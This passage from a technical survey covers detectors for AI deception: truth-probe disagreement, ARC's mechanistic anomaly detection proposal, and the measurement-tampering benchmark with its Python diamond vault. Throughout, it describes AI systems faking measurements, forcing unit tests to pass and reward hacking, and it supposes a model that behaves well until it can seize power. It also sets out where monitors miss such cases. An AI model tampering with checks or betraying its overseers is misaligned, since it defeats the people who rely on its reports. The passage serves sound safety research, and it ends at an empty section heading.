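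This may be because, in EleutherAI's plots for the population questions, the pattern that separated normal from anomalous inputs at layer 4 persisted through the rest of the network. The team suggested that an intervention in layer 1 might remove the "Bob" label and affect the accuracy of every later probe. Since each probe's features include the effects of all earlier heads, the same signal would reappear at every layer. If so, much of what probe shift detects is the model's use of the name rather than a conflict between truth and output.

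The detector seems to recognise the Bob context even when Alice's and Bob's answers agree, but a conflict between them makes this easier. Its average AUROC was 0.847 where the answers agree and 0.842 where they differ, but these averages include SciQ and sentiment, where the detector failed. On seven of the other eight datasets it did better when the answers differed, and on the eighth, addition, it was perfect either way. On NLI, its AUROC was 0.974 when the answers differed and 0.882 when they agreed.

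### Errors in the estimated effects

All these features are estimates and can be far off. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with actual replacements. On two tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, the average error for the five most influential components was about 20% of the range of true effects. On a third task, which tested factual recall, it was 53%.

They trace most of this error to the nonlinear response of the layers after the replaced component. This affects the two halves of probe shift unequally, because the estimated effect on a probe involves only the layers up to that probe, which is itself linear, while the estimated effect on the output also involves every later layer. Some of the apparent disagreement between probe and model may therefore be approximation error. Fitting an anomaly score on trusted inputs can account for the usual size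 of that error, but the size may be different on hard questions.

Errors can also hide a real effect. Kramár and colleagues explain that when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change barely affects the head. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though a full replacement might redirect the head's attention entirely. In another failure, a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in one of them makes the estimated total far too small.

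Better estimates are possible with more computation. Zhang and Wang's correction uses an extra gradient calculation to measure the curvature of the output. Applied in five steps, it cut the error on Llama from 19.8% to 3.5% for a task of choosing the name that completes a sentence, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% for factual recall. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead make a few actual replacements and use them to correct the remaining estimates. This reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%. But an anomaly detector needs the effects for each input, and on single prompts the improvement was at most 26%.

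### Tracing what a truth probe relies on

Probe shift reduces each head's influence to a single number. Palit, Draye and colleagues trace a probe's score back to more interpretable features in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They approximate the model's feed-forward blocks with a network in which only a few features are active at a time. For each prompt, they then build one graph of the features that contribute to a probe's score and another of those that contribute to the next token. They do this for four probes, covering toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

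To check the graphs, they removed features from the model and measured what changed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the score fell from 41.9 to 29.8 and the token changed in 25% of cases. Removing the features shared by the two graphs cut the truthfulness score to 2.9 and changed the token in 67% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, removing the truthfulness probe's own features barely affected its score.

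These removals matter because attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same input and can't by themselves establish what information a model uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The removals also show that a probe and the model's output can depend on different features when nothing is wrong. Palit and colleagues trained their probes on concepts and not on the model's output, so the gap between those features is probably larger than with EleutherAI's probes. A gap is suspicious only if it is unusual compared with the gaps on trusted inputs.

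The graphs also predicted how accurate a probe would be. Palit and colleagues described each graph with 35 structural measures, such as how much a few features dominate it, and averaged these over prompts for each concept and layer. A model trained on the averages ranked probes by accuracy with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind, where a probe for truth and a probe for the model's output could both do well. And because the measures are averages, they don't show whether a probe is reliable on a particular input.

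Inspecting individual features may be more useful for telling rival probes apart. One of the most informative features for the truthfulness probe responded strongly to the names of cities and countries. This feature helps on a dataset with many false statements like "The Capital of France is Berlin", but it is a poor reason to call a statement about chemistry false. A person who found this could reject the probe, or at least distrust it outside geography, before it makes a mistake.

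### Comparing rival probes

EleutherAI's detector compares each probe with the model's output, and its probes all have the same target. Palit and colleagues use one probe per concept at each layer. Neither method examines several rival truth probes at once. If a truth probe and an output probe both fit the trusted data, neither method directly compares what the two probes rely on.

The probe shift formula could be adapted to do this. For two candidate probes at the same layer, with weights $u$ and $v$, the feature for head $k$ would be $(u-v)^\top \delta_k$. Suppose both probes give log-odds of 2 on a new input, but the first relies mainly on head A and the second on head B. The variance of their outputs is zero, but the new features for those heads would be large. These features would also avoid the approximation error from the layers after the probes, because the calculation no longer uses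 the model's final output.

An anomaly detector could flag a coincidental agreement, such as when a truth probe and an output probe both output "true" because Bob's rule happens to be right. It could just as easily flag two good probes that read the same fact from different places. The detector would have to learn from the trusted set which differences are normal, and easy questions may not show the full range of normal differences.

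## Flagging when acceptable explanations disagree

The detectors described so far learn what is normal by fitting a distribution to features of trusted inputs. Paul Christiano's proposal, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2022, starts instead from an explanation of the model's behaviour. The detector considers every part of the explanation that would account for nearly all of the behaviour on trusted data, and flags a new output if any of these partial explanations does not account for it. Disagreement between partial explanations is therefore the anomaly test. Nobody has built such a detector.

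### The normal reason

In the vault example, when the diamond stays put, millions of pixels form its image, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. This pattern is far too specific to be a coincidence. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of how the predictor's weights and the distribution of its inputs give rise to it. The fact that training rewarded accurate predictions isn't enough, because it explains where the weights came from, not how they work.

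Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The picture normally stays steady because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays just as steady, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that the normal explanation would fail even for a replica accurate to the atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave identical atoms in the same place.

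A large model probably has many reasons for the same prediction. Tampering could be one of them even if the trusted set contains no tampering, since the model may still give tampering a small probability. The detector has to handle this without knowing which reasons are bad.

### Plausibly good sets of reasons

In Christiano's simplest case, there are $N$ separate reasons why the diamond might appear safe. Let $p_k$ be the share of such predictions on trusted data that reason $k$ accounts for, with the shares adding up to 1. Careful preparation of the data may justify a limit, $\varepsilon$, on the total share of all bad reasons. A set of reasons $S$ is then "plausibly good" if

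$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

For a new input $x$, let $r_k(x)$ be the fraction of the prediction that is due to reason $k$. The detector computes the smallest fraction that any plausibly good set explains:

$$m(x) = \min_{S \text{ plausibly good}} \; \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x)$$

A low value means that some set of reasons explains nearly all the trusted predictions but not this one.

Suppose reason 1 is that nobody tries to steal the diamond, reason 2 is that a guard stops a thief, and reason 3 is that someone tampers with the cameras. Their shares, invented for this example, are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The detector has these shares but no label showing which reason is the bad one.

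| Set | Share | Plausibly good at ε = 0.05 | Plausibly good at ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.90 | no | no |
| {1, 3} | 0.94 | no | yes |
| {1, 2} | 0.96 | yes | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.00 | yes | yes |

At ε = 0.05, every plausibly good set contains reasons 1 and 2, so a prediction due entirely to either of them passes. The detector flags a prediction due to reason 3, which scores 0 because {1, 2} leaves it unexplained. At ε = 0.07, {1, 3} also qualifies, so the detector flags predictions due to reason 2 as well. At ε = 0.03, only the full set qualifies, so tampering passes, but that limit is too low because tampering has a share of 0.04.

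The rule is simpler when a single reason is responsible for a prediction. The largest set without reason $k$ has a share of $1-p_k$, so the detector flags reason $k$ exactly when $p_k \le \varepsilon$, which means it flags rare mechanisms. The sets matter more when several reasons contribute. If a prediction is 70% due to reason 1, 20% to reason 2 and 10% to reason 3, then at ε = 0.05 a set can omit only reason 3, and the score is 0.9. At ε = 0.07 a set can omit reason 2 or reason 3 but not both, and the score is 0.8.

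If ε is an upper limit, the set of all good reasons is plausibly good, so a prediction due entirely to bad reasons always gets a score of 0. However, the detector can also raise false alarms on rare good reasons. In Christiano's extreme case, there are a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. Christiano thinks such false alarms can be managed by using a smaller ε or by asking the AI for plans that work for roughly the usual mix of reasons.

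ARC researcher Mark Xu was similarly optimistic in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. He estimated that a detector with a million clean examples could flag every new mechanism and still raise false alarms on only about one in a million further inputs from the same source. That seems right if the model has few mechanisms. But if it has a billion equally common ones, a million examples cover at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new input would use an unfamiliar mechanism.

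### Candidates that fit too easily

The verdict also depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's behaviour. If it splits reason 1 into a thousand equal parts, say by the exact lighting in the vault, each part has a share of 0.0009. At ε = 0.05, a plausibly good set can omit any one of these parts, so the detector flags a prediction due to that part even though nobody tried to steal the diamond. Only predictions due to reason 2 pass, because its share is still 0.06. In the extreme case, a set could include reason 1 "except on this input". That set would explain the trusted data as well as before but would not explain the new prediction.

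Christiano therefore wants choosing subsets to resemble picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can single out individual cases. ARC had no formal account of which divisions are legitimate, and a usable theory of explanation would have to include one.

Truth probes have the same weakness. If a probe has more weights than there are trusted examples, there is usually a direction that is perpendicular to all the trusted activations but not to the activations on a new input. Adding a multiple of this direction to the probe's weights leaves every trusted score unchanged and can move the new score to any value. So some probes that fit the trusted data output "true" for the new input, and others output "false". A detector that considered every probe that fits would flag nearly every new input, so it has to restrict the candidates, just as Christiano has to restrict the subsets.

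Both methods take the worst case over candidates that fit the trusted data, at least if one disagreeing probe is enough to raise a flag. Using the variance of the log-odds is more lenient, because many agreeing probes can outweigh one that differs slightly. The methods also use different candidates, since probes give answers and explanations give reasons for an output. If a guard stops a thief in a new way, the diamond is still there, and good truth probes could all answer "yes" even though some plausibly good explanations don't cover the prediction. On a hard question that the model answers by its usual method, the probes might disagree even though every plausibly good explanation covers the answer.

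### False alarms on harmless novelty

The main objection is that a harmless new solution looks as suspicious as tampering. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, the share of reason 2 is close to zero, and the detector flags any successful defence. Christiano raised this problem in the original proposal and considered it much more serious than false alarms on familiar inputs.

Filan asked Xu to suppose that the AI has always protected the diamond by building walls, and one day the devil appears and demands a game of chess for it. The AI would have to think about something entirely new, and Xu agreed that winning the game would probably count as a different mechanism. A more practical example is a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to come up with an unprecedented plan to deflect it, but not one to take over while everyone is distracted.

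Quirky models could have a milder form of the problem. A model might rarely use a method for Alice's easy questions but often use it for her hard ones. That method would have a small share on the trusted set, so the detector would flag honest answers to hard questions.

Christiano gives two partial replies. First, an AI limited to the normal mechanism could still find solutions too complicated for people to follow, as long as the diamond appears on camera in the usual way. Second, if the goal is to catch a model that turns on its overseers, people may be able to review every unfamiliar case. Both replies are weaker if harmless unfamiliar cases are common.

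In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, predicts constant false alarms, for instance whenever a thief uses a somewhat different drill. Others at ARC expected only stranger events to cause them. Matolcsi doubts that this disagreement has a definite meaning, because there is no working algorithm to argue about.

### Two sensors and a common cause

Christiano's more ambitious reply adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu describes the aim as requiring the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, while allowing it to be in the vault for any reason. With only the camera, the detector has no way to identify where the part of the causal chain that keeps the diamond safe ends and the part that makes it appear on camera begins. Adding the pressure plate lets it look for the point where the two sensors' causal histories meet.

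Suppose each sensor reports a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in 25% of cases. In Xu's example, both report one in 50% of cases, because the diamond's presence causes both reports. Their covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the diamond's presence explains nearly all of it.

For a new input on which both sensors report a diamond, the detector searches for a partial explanation that meets three conditions:

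1. On the trusted data, it explains nearly all of the joint behaviour of the two sensors (99.9% of the variance in Xu's example).
2. On the new input, it explains why the camera reports a diamond and, separately, why the plate does.
3. On the new input, it doesn't explain why both report a diamond together.

The detector flags the input if such an explanation exists. When a thief has tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include the separate effects on the camera and the plate but omit their joint effect. Joint tampering was so rare in the trusted data that an explanation without the joint effect fits that data almost as well.

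The search fails if the AI has really protected the diamond, even through a new defence such as winning a chess game. An explanation of either sensor must include the link from the new defence to the diamond's safety. An explanation of the trusted data must include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement of the two sensors. Together these links explain the joint report, so no explanation can meet the third condition.

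The method works only if a partial explanation can contain the fact that the camera reports a diamond and the fact that the plate reports a diamond without containing their conjunction. This is odd because the two facts together imply the conjunction, and Xu admits that it sounds absurd. It makes more sense for the kind of explanation ARC was using at the time, which tracks averages and covariances as separate quantities. Christiano put the idea aside until ARC had a better account of explanation.

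A later version relies on tampering being fragile. If someone carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. By contrast, a thief may take the diamond if an honest guard carries out only half of the guard's plan, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. A detector could therefore run the predictor on subsets of the proposed actions and flag the plan if any subset leads to contradictory sensor readings.

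Matolcsi calls this clever but has several doubts. The number of subsets doubles with every extra action, although an efficient search might make this manageable. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and then carrying out only half of its plan might produce no tampering instead of a contradiction. The worst problem for the false alarm rate is that the thief may be attacking the cameras too. An honest guard then has to defend every camera, and carrying out only half of its plan would leave some of them showing a false picture, so the detector would flag the guard. ARC acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

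### A betrayal for the usual reason

The method could also miss a real betrayal. Christiano hoped it would catch a model that behaves well only until it can seize power. Matolcsi suspects that such a model betrays people for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to do whatever best serves its long-term power.

Xu had an answer for at least some cases. Suppose a model checks the date and behaves well only before day 50, and all its training takes place before then. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training must rely on the check always giving the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector flags the model without having to predict what it will do. But as Xu concedes, the detector could flag a harmless model for the same reason the first time it encounters the year 2024. Defining the usual explanation too narrowly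 causes false alarms like this one, while a broad definition may cover the betrayal too and so miss it, and it isn't clear that any definition avoids both problems.

### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

There may also be mechanisms that are truly different but that no efficient method can distinguish. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility with prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

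$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

that is, whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Someone who searches for a number that passes the test and has some property that is rare among primes might well find a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for plans with good-looking results might find tampering.

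Primes and Carmichael numbers aren't a real counterexample to the claim that "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", because better tests than the Fermat test do separate them. But people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a reliable and efficient alternative, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a better one automatically. ARC estimated a chance of about 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

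If no efficient method can tell two distinct mechanisms apart, training cannot produce a truth probe that recognises tampering, because such a probe would itself be an efficient method of telling them apart. Truth probes and anomaly detectors would then miss the same cases, however different their designs.

### Where the programme stands

Matolcsi's greatest worry, above any of these theoretical obstacles, is that ARC didn't know what any of its planned algorithms would look like. ARC recommends Matolcsi's criticism to its readers. In a 2025 reply to another post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher named false positives in anomaly detection as one of the three biggest objections. The researcher still thought a theory of explanation that worked on neural networks would be useful for something, even if the plans for anomaly detection changed.

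A second reply, from 2026, sets out a bolder plan. ARC had expected to take some facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess, which raised the worry that "the model tells the truth" might also be taken as given. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to take only facts about outside data as given. For a trillion-parameter network, it hopes to learn a single explanation of about the same size during training. These aims make the programme easier to prove wrong, but they concern how to find explanations and offer no new way to separate harmless novelty from tampering.

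ARC has now mostly deprioritized anomaly detection itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview of the agenda from one researcher's perspective, lists it as an optional ingredient. The researcher writes that many colleagues are still optimistic, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives the wider programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete (*Returning to ARC*). Christiano also sees a significant chance that, if the programme is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

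If it could, Christiano expects that an estimator could give the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that this probability would jump when a model began a takeover attempt. That would catch many attempts without any definition of a normal reason. It would not catch a model that could also deceive the investigators. For that case, Christiano thinks ARC would still have to work out how to refer to the causes of people's observations, not just the observations.

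## Disagreeing measurements and unusual activations in tampering detection

ARC's detector is only a proposal, but *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests much simpler detectors on a version of the vault problem. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements of an outcome so that they all indicate success when the outcome didn't happen. For example, a coding model might force its unit tests to pass without completing the task.

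One detector in this early experiment learns from inputs on which measurements, such as the readings of several sensors, disagree. Another learns how unusual an input's activations are. The experiment tested both signals on the same data, though the disagreement was among measurements, not truth probes.

### Faking a diamond in Python

In the simplest dataset, the vault is a Python list that starts with one diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run a few lines of code that can change the list or the functions that inspect it. Afterwards, three measurements check whether the highest shine of any item is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". A real diamond passes all three.

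In one of the paper's examples, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list and the robber takes the last item, so the diamond is safe. In another, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list, makes the vault always report a shine of 5, and makes the printout always show a diamond. The robber again takes the last item, which is now the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive. The table also includes a plain theft and a tampering attempt that leaves out the printout.

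| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Printout | Diamond safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber takes the glass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robber takes the diamond | no | no | no | no |
| Robber takes the diamond, two measurements faked | yes | yes | no | no |
| Robber takes the diamond, all three faked | yes | yes | yes | no |

Roger and colleagues call the first row a real positive and the last a fake positive. A detector has to tell these two apart, so the AUROCs for this benchmark compare only fake positives with real ones.

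The trusted set contains 5,000 snippets built from 29 "easy" templates, which never produce a fake positive, so the measurements always match the truth. The 20,000 untrusted snippets also draw on 76 "hard" templates. About 40% of these snippets are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative measurements and 15% have a mixture. During training, the detectors have access to the measurements but not to the truth about any untrusted snippet.

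Both detectors use the same measurement predictor. For the diamond task, Roger and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Codegen 350M, a small language model trained on code, to predict each measurement and whether all three would be positive. To predict faked measurements well, the model may have to infer what happened to the diamond, or at least that something odd happened to the vault. Each detector is a linear probe on the activations at the last position, where the model predicts whether all three measurements will be positive.

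### Probing for evidence of tamper

Checking whether the measurements disagree would miss every fake positive, because by definition its measurements agree. The idea behind "probing for evidence of tamper" is that failed tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model. Training uses two groups:

- all the trusted snippets, labelled "no tampering"
- the untrusted snippets with mixed measurements, labelled "tampering"

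With the proportions above, the second group has about 3,000 snippets. The probe then scores snippets whose measurements are all positive. It was not trained on any such snippets from the untrusted data. Unlike truth-probe disagreement, disagreement between the measurements is used only to label training data.

Those labels have the same ambiguity as a truth probe's labels. "Someone tampered" and "the measurements will disagree" fit them equally well, but only the first is true of a fake positive. Roger and colleagues deliberately caused this failure in a variant of another dataset by adding text that stated whether the measurements would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe stopped working, presumably because it had learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence. Training the whole model from scratch on the same labels worked much better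 than training a probe on the measurement predictor, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 for some versions.

Another possible shortcut is for the probe to recognise untrusted inputs in general, since every "no tampering" example is trusted and every "tampering" example is untrusted. One variation makes this harder by adding untrusted snippets with three negative measurements to the "no tampering" group. It worked about as well as the original on the diamond task, which suggests that the probe had learned more than the shortcut there. It worked less well on a dataset of stories, where the shortcut may have helped more.

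The method also needs failed tampering attempts as training data. An AI system under pressure to avoid leaving evidence might often tamper successfully and almost never produce inconsistent measurements. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the system to tamper with less pressure to keep measurements consistent.

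### Dirtiness probing

"Dirtiness probing" ignores snippets with mixed measurements. It trains a probe to separate trusted from untrusted snippets among those with three positive measurements, and uses the probe's score for "untrusted" as a measure of suspicion. On the diamond task, the trusted set has about 2,500 examples, and the untrusted set has 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones.

Four-fifths of the examples in the untrusted group are real positives, and the labels don't distinguish them from the fakes. The method relies on the fakes differing more from the trusted examples than the real positives do. A perfect classifier would be useless if no real positive in the untrusted data resembled a trusted one, because it would label real positives and fakes alike "untrusted" with complete confidence. A linear probe can do better because its score keeps rising as an input moves further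 from the trusted examples in the relevant direction.

The resulting score is close to an anomaly score, but it measures unusualness in a single direction. Suppose the activations $h$ of trusted and untrusted positives follow bell curves with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_U$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The ideal probe's log-odds for "untrusted" are then

$$s(h) = (\mu_U-\mu_T)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + c$$

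where $c$ is a constant. With two uncorrelated features of variance 1, a trusted mean of (0, 0) and an untrusted mean of (2, 0), this is $2h_1 + c$. An input at (0, 5) gets the same score as the average trusted example, although its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean is 5. The dirtiness probe can thus ignore oddities that have nothing to do with the untrusted data, but it can also miss a new kind of tampering that is unusual in some other way.

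Roger and colleagues exclude inputs with negative measurements because these inputs are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering. They also suspect that the position where the probe reads the activations matters. Unusual activations at the position where the model predicts the combined measurement are more likely to concern the measurements than, say, the style of the code.

### Results on the diamond task

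With Codegen 350M, probing for evidence of tamper had an AUROC of 0.93 and dirtiness probing had one of 0.91. To choose a threshold without labels, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of inputs with all-positive measurements and treated one curve as the fake positives. They aimed to miss 5% of fake positives and missed 3.8% with the tamper probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. They warn that choosing a threshold could be harder on real data, where the scores might form several clusters.

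The low miss rates may come with many false alarms. If the real and fake scores followed bell curves of equal width, thresholds this strict would also flag about 38% of real positives with the tamper probe and 47% with the dirtiness probe. The true rates could be quite different because the curves may have different widths, but an AUROC slightly above 0.9 usually means the real and fake scores overlap a lot.

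The miss rates also don't show whether the probes miss the same fakes. The share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%, and would be about 0.13% if the misses were independent. Roger and colleagues don't report this share, which is the number that matters most when deciding whether to run both.

The detectors performed similarly on snippets built only from hard templates that were absent from training, so they hadn't just memorised particular tricks. But they also performed similarly after Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords, symbols and common words with random letters. The researchers take this as a hint that the model was mostly finding patterns in the generated data and making little use of its knowledge of code. Success on this dataset may therefore be weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on more realistic ones.

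The test set also leaves out snippets in which the diamond is safe and all the measurements are positive, but at least one would have been positive even without the diamond. These cases would best separate a truth detector from a tampering detector, since a truth probe should pass them and an anomaly detector might well flag them. Roger and colleagues excluded them because either kind of detector could be used to discourage tampering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test set can't show this difference, which a combined detector would have to deal with.

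### Mixed results on four datasets

The other three datasets are less artificial in some ways and much harder. In the generated stories, an AI system has a profit target, and an auditor checks a bank's website, phones the bank and looks into the transactions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find. In the text properties dataset, a prompt lists conditions and the changes to make to a text if each one holds. The ground truth is whether the last condition holds, and the measurements check for the three changes it would trigger. In the function correctness dataset, the measurements are 5 to 10 test cases for a program, and a fake positive is a wrong program that passes them all.

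| Dataset | Is disagreement good evidence of tampering? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Yes | Four techniques, including both probes, beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Yes | Tamper probe best but far from perfect, dirtiness probe somewhat worse |
| Text properties | No | Both probes beat the baselines, but the tamper probe was still well short of a probe trained on the truth |
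| Function correctness | No | Neither probe beat the baselines |

The simple baselines include fine-tuning a model on the trusted set alone and using the measurement predictor's own confidence. Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the true labels to estimate what was achievable. On the diamond task, none of the best techniques came close to this standard according to the paper's main text, but four did according to its summary table.

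Innocent disagreement is one reason for the weaker results on the last two datasets. One wrong program in the paper is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so it is a fake positive. If the tests had also included 1 + 2 = 3, the measurements would have disagreed because of an ordinary bug rather than a failed attempt to deceive anyone. In the untrusted data, 45% of the programs pass some tests and fail others, so the tamper probe's "tampering" examples are mostly ordinary mistakes.

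Measurements of the text properties can also disagree by chance, for example when an unrelated condition adds a reference to a film but nothing adds a prediction. The tamper probe still did notably better than the baselines, so this chance disagreement weakened its signal but did not eliminate it.

Even probes trained on the true labels did badly on function correctness, and Roger and colleagues consider this the main reason every technique scored low there. They also say it is unclear whether the failures on these two datasets reveal realistic problems with the techniques or just show that the datasets imitate tampering poorly.

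Another possible explanation is program length in the function dataset. The trusted programs all have four lines or fewer, and the untrusted ones are mostly or entirely longer. A probe trained to find either mixed measurements or untrusted positives could do well in training by detecting program length. If both probes did this, they would raise false alarms on the same long, correct programs.

### The proposed ensemble

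Roger and colleagues recommend ensembles of techniques with complementary strengths, especially for developers who want to be cautious or who don't know how common fake positives are. They report no test of one. Their example also doesn't pair the tamper probe with the dirtiness probe. It pairs the tamper probe with "probing after concept erasure", or PACE, which works in three steps:

1. Average the activations of untrusted inputs with all-positive measurements, and separately those of the other untrusted inputs.
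2. Remove from every input's activations the direction that connects the two averages, so that a linear probe can no longer use it to predict the combined measurement.
3. Train a probe on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive.

On the trusted set, this label is also the truth. PACE is therefore a truth probe that erases one rival candidate, "the measurements are all positive", to try to rule it out. An ensemble of PACE and the tamper probe would combine a truth probe with a detector that learned from disagreeing measurements.

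The case for this pair comes from experiments on the diamond task that varied the proportions of real and fake positives. The tamper probe and the dirtiness probe stayed accurate across the whole range, but PACE did better than either when fakes were common relative to real positives. So the best technique changes with the proportions, but these results don't show that the techniques make different mistakes on the same inputs.

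The closest thing to evidence on shared errors comes from eight versions of the diamond dataset, each leaving out a different quarter of the hard templates. Roger and colleagues note that performance was "somewhat correlated" across versions, which seems to mean that a version that was hard for one technique was often hard for others. This is mildly discouraging, but two techniques can perform equally well on a dataset on average and still miss different examples.

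### Later work on tampering and complementary signals

No one seems to have published a test of the proposed ensemble, or of how much the tamper and dirtiness probes' errors overlap. Erik Jenner, who treats tampering as a central example of a mechanistic anomaly, had written by April 2024 that Redwood Research, which created the benchmark, had no concrete plans to follow it up.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamonds and the stories with a method that uses disagreement between candidate truth features. They train two classifiers, both of which must fit the trusted labels, and push them to disagree on a few untrusted inputs. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a good outcome according to the classifier meant to track the truth, and $p_2$ the probability according to the one meant to track the measurements.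 Training selects the inputs with the highest values of $(1-p_1)\,p_2$ and adds the penalty

$$-\log(1-p_1) - \log p_2$$

for each. Suppose $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.8$ on one selected input. The penalty is 1.14, and it drops to 0.16 if training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.95. The classifiers thus become confident about a disagreement that was only slight at first.

On the diamonds, this method came within 0.01 AUROC of the tamper probe. On the stories it was further behind, though well ahead of the simple baselines. It uses no measurements from the untrusted data, so it could still work against an AI system that never leaves traces of failed tampering. But it needs an assumption about how often the two classifiers should disagree. Daniels and colleagues assumed at least 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted inputs were fake positives. They suggest anomaly detection might help set this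 rate, provided it doesn't flag unfamiliar inputs on which truth and measurements still match. They also warn that the classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

Their rerun of the tamper probe reached an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 in the earlier work. They suspect that random differences in training the measurement predictor caused the improvement. If so, the gap of 0.02 between the tamper and dirtiness probes on Codegen 350M is too small to show which is better. Daniels and colleagues didn't test the dirtiness probe or an ensemble.

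Papers on related problems often call signals complementary without measuring how much they overlap. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a monitor on the activations of models that exploit flaws in how their answers are graded. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read only the answers. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 1. Because they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth, an exploit that only the monitor caught would count as a false alarm, so the scores can't show whether the monitor catches exploits that GPT-4o misses.

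Lyons Keenan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that two detectors can fail on different inputs. Their anomaly detector makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted inputs. If the correlation is weak, the model probably handles the new input by a different mechanism. Because the score doesn't use activations, they expect its errors to be decorrelated from those of activation-based detectors. On language models with backdoors, it had an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where attackers had disguised the activations well enough to defeat activation-based detectors. But both kinds of detector look for anomalies, and they differ most clearly when an attacker has targeted one of them. The results don't show whether an anomaly score and a disagreement signal would differ as much on ordinary tampering.

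## Requiring both signals before flagging

None of the researchers discussed so far tested a rule that flags an input only if probe disagreement and the anomaly score both exceed their thresholds. But the rule's performance follows from each detector's error rates and how often the two make the same mistakes, so it is possible to calculate when the rule would be worth using.

### Which inputs each rule flags

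A monitor could also flag an input if either score exceeds its threshold. Or it could add the scores, perhaps with different weights, and apply one threshold to the total.

| Truth probes | Anomaly score | "Both" rule | "Either" rule | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Low | Pass | Pass | Usually pass |
| Disagree | Low | Pass | Flag | Flag if the disagreement is large enough |
| Agree | High | Pass | Flag | Flag if the anomaly score is high enough |
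| Disagree | High | Flag | Flag | Usually flag |

The rules differ most when only one signal is high. The "both" rule passes harmless inputs that raise only one signal, such as a hard question that makes the probes disagree or an odd writing style that raises the anomaly score. But it also passes a lie that every probe classifies as true, however strange the activations are, and a lie that makes the probes disagree but produces ordinary activations.

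A weighted score accounts for the strength of each signal. Suppose the two scores are independent on normal inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Requiring both scores to exceed 1.645 then gives the same false-alarm rate as requiring their sum to exceed 3.97. The "both" rule flags an input that scores 1.7 on each detector, but the sum rule does not, because the total is only 3.4. An input with scores of 4.5 and 0 is flagged only by the sum rule.

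### What shared errors do to the rates

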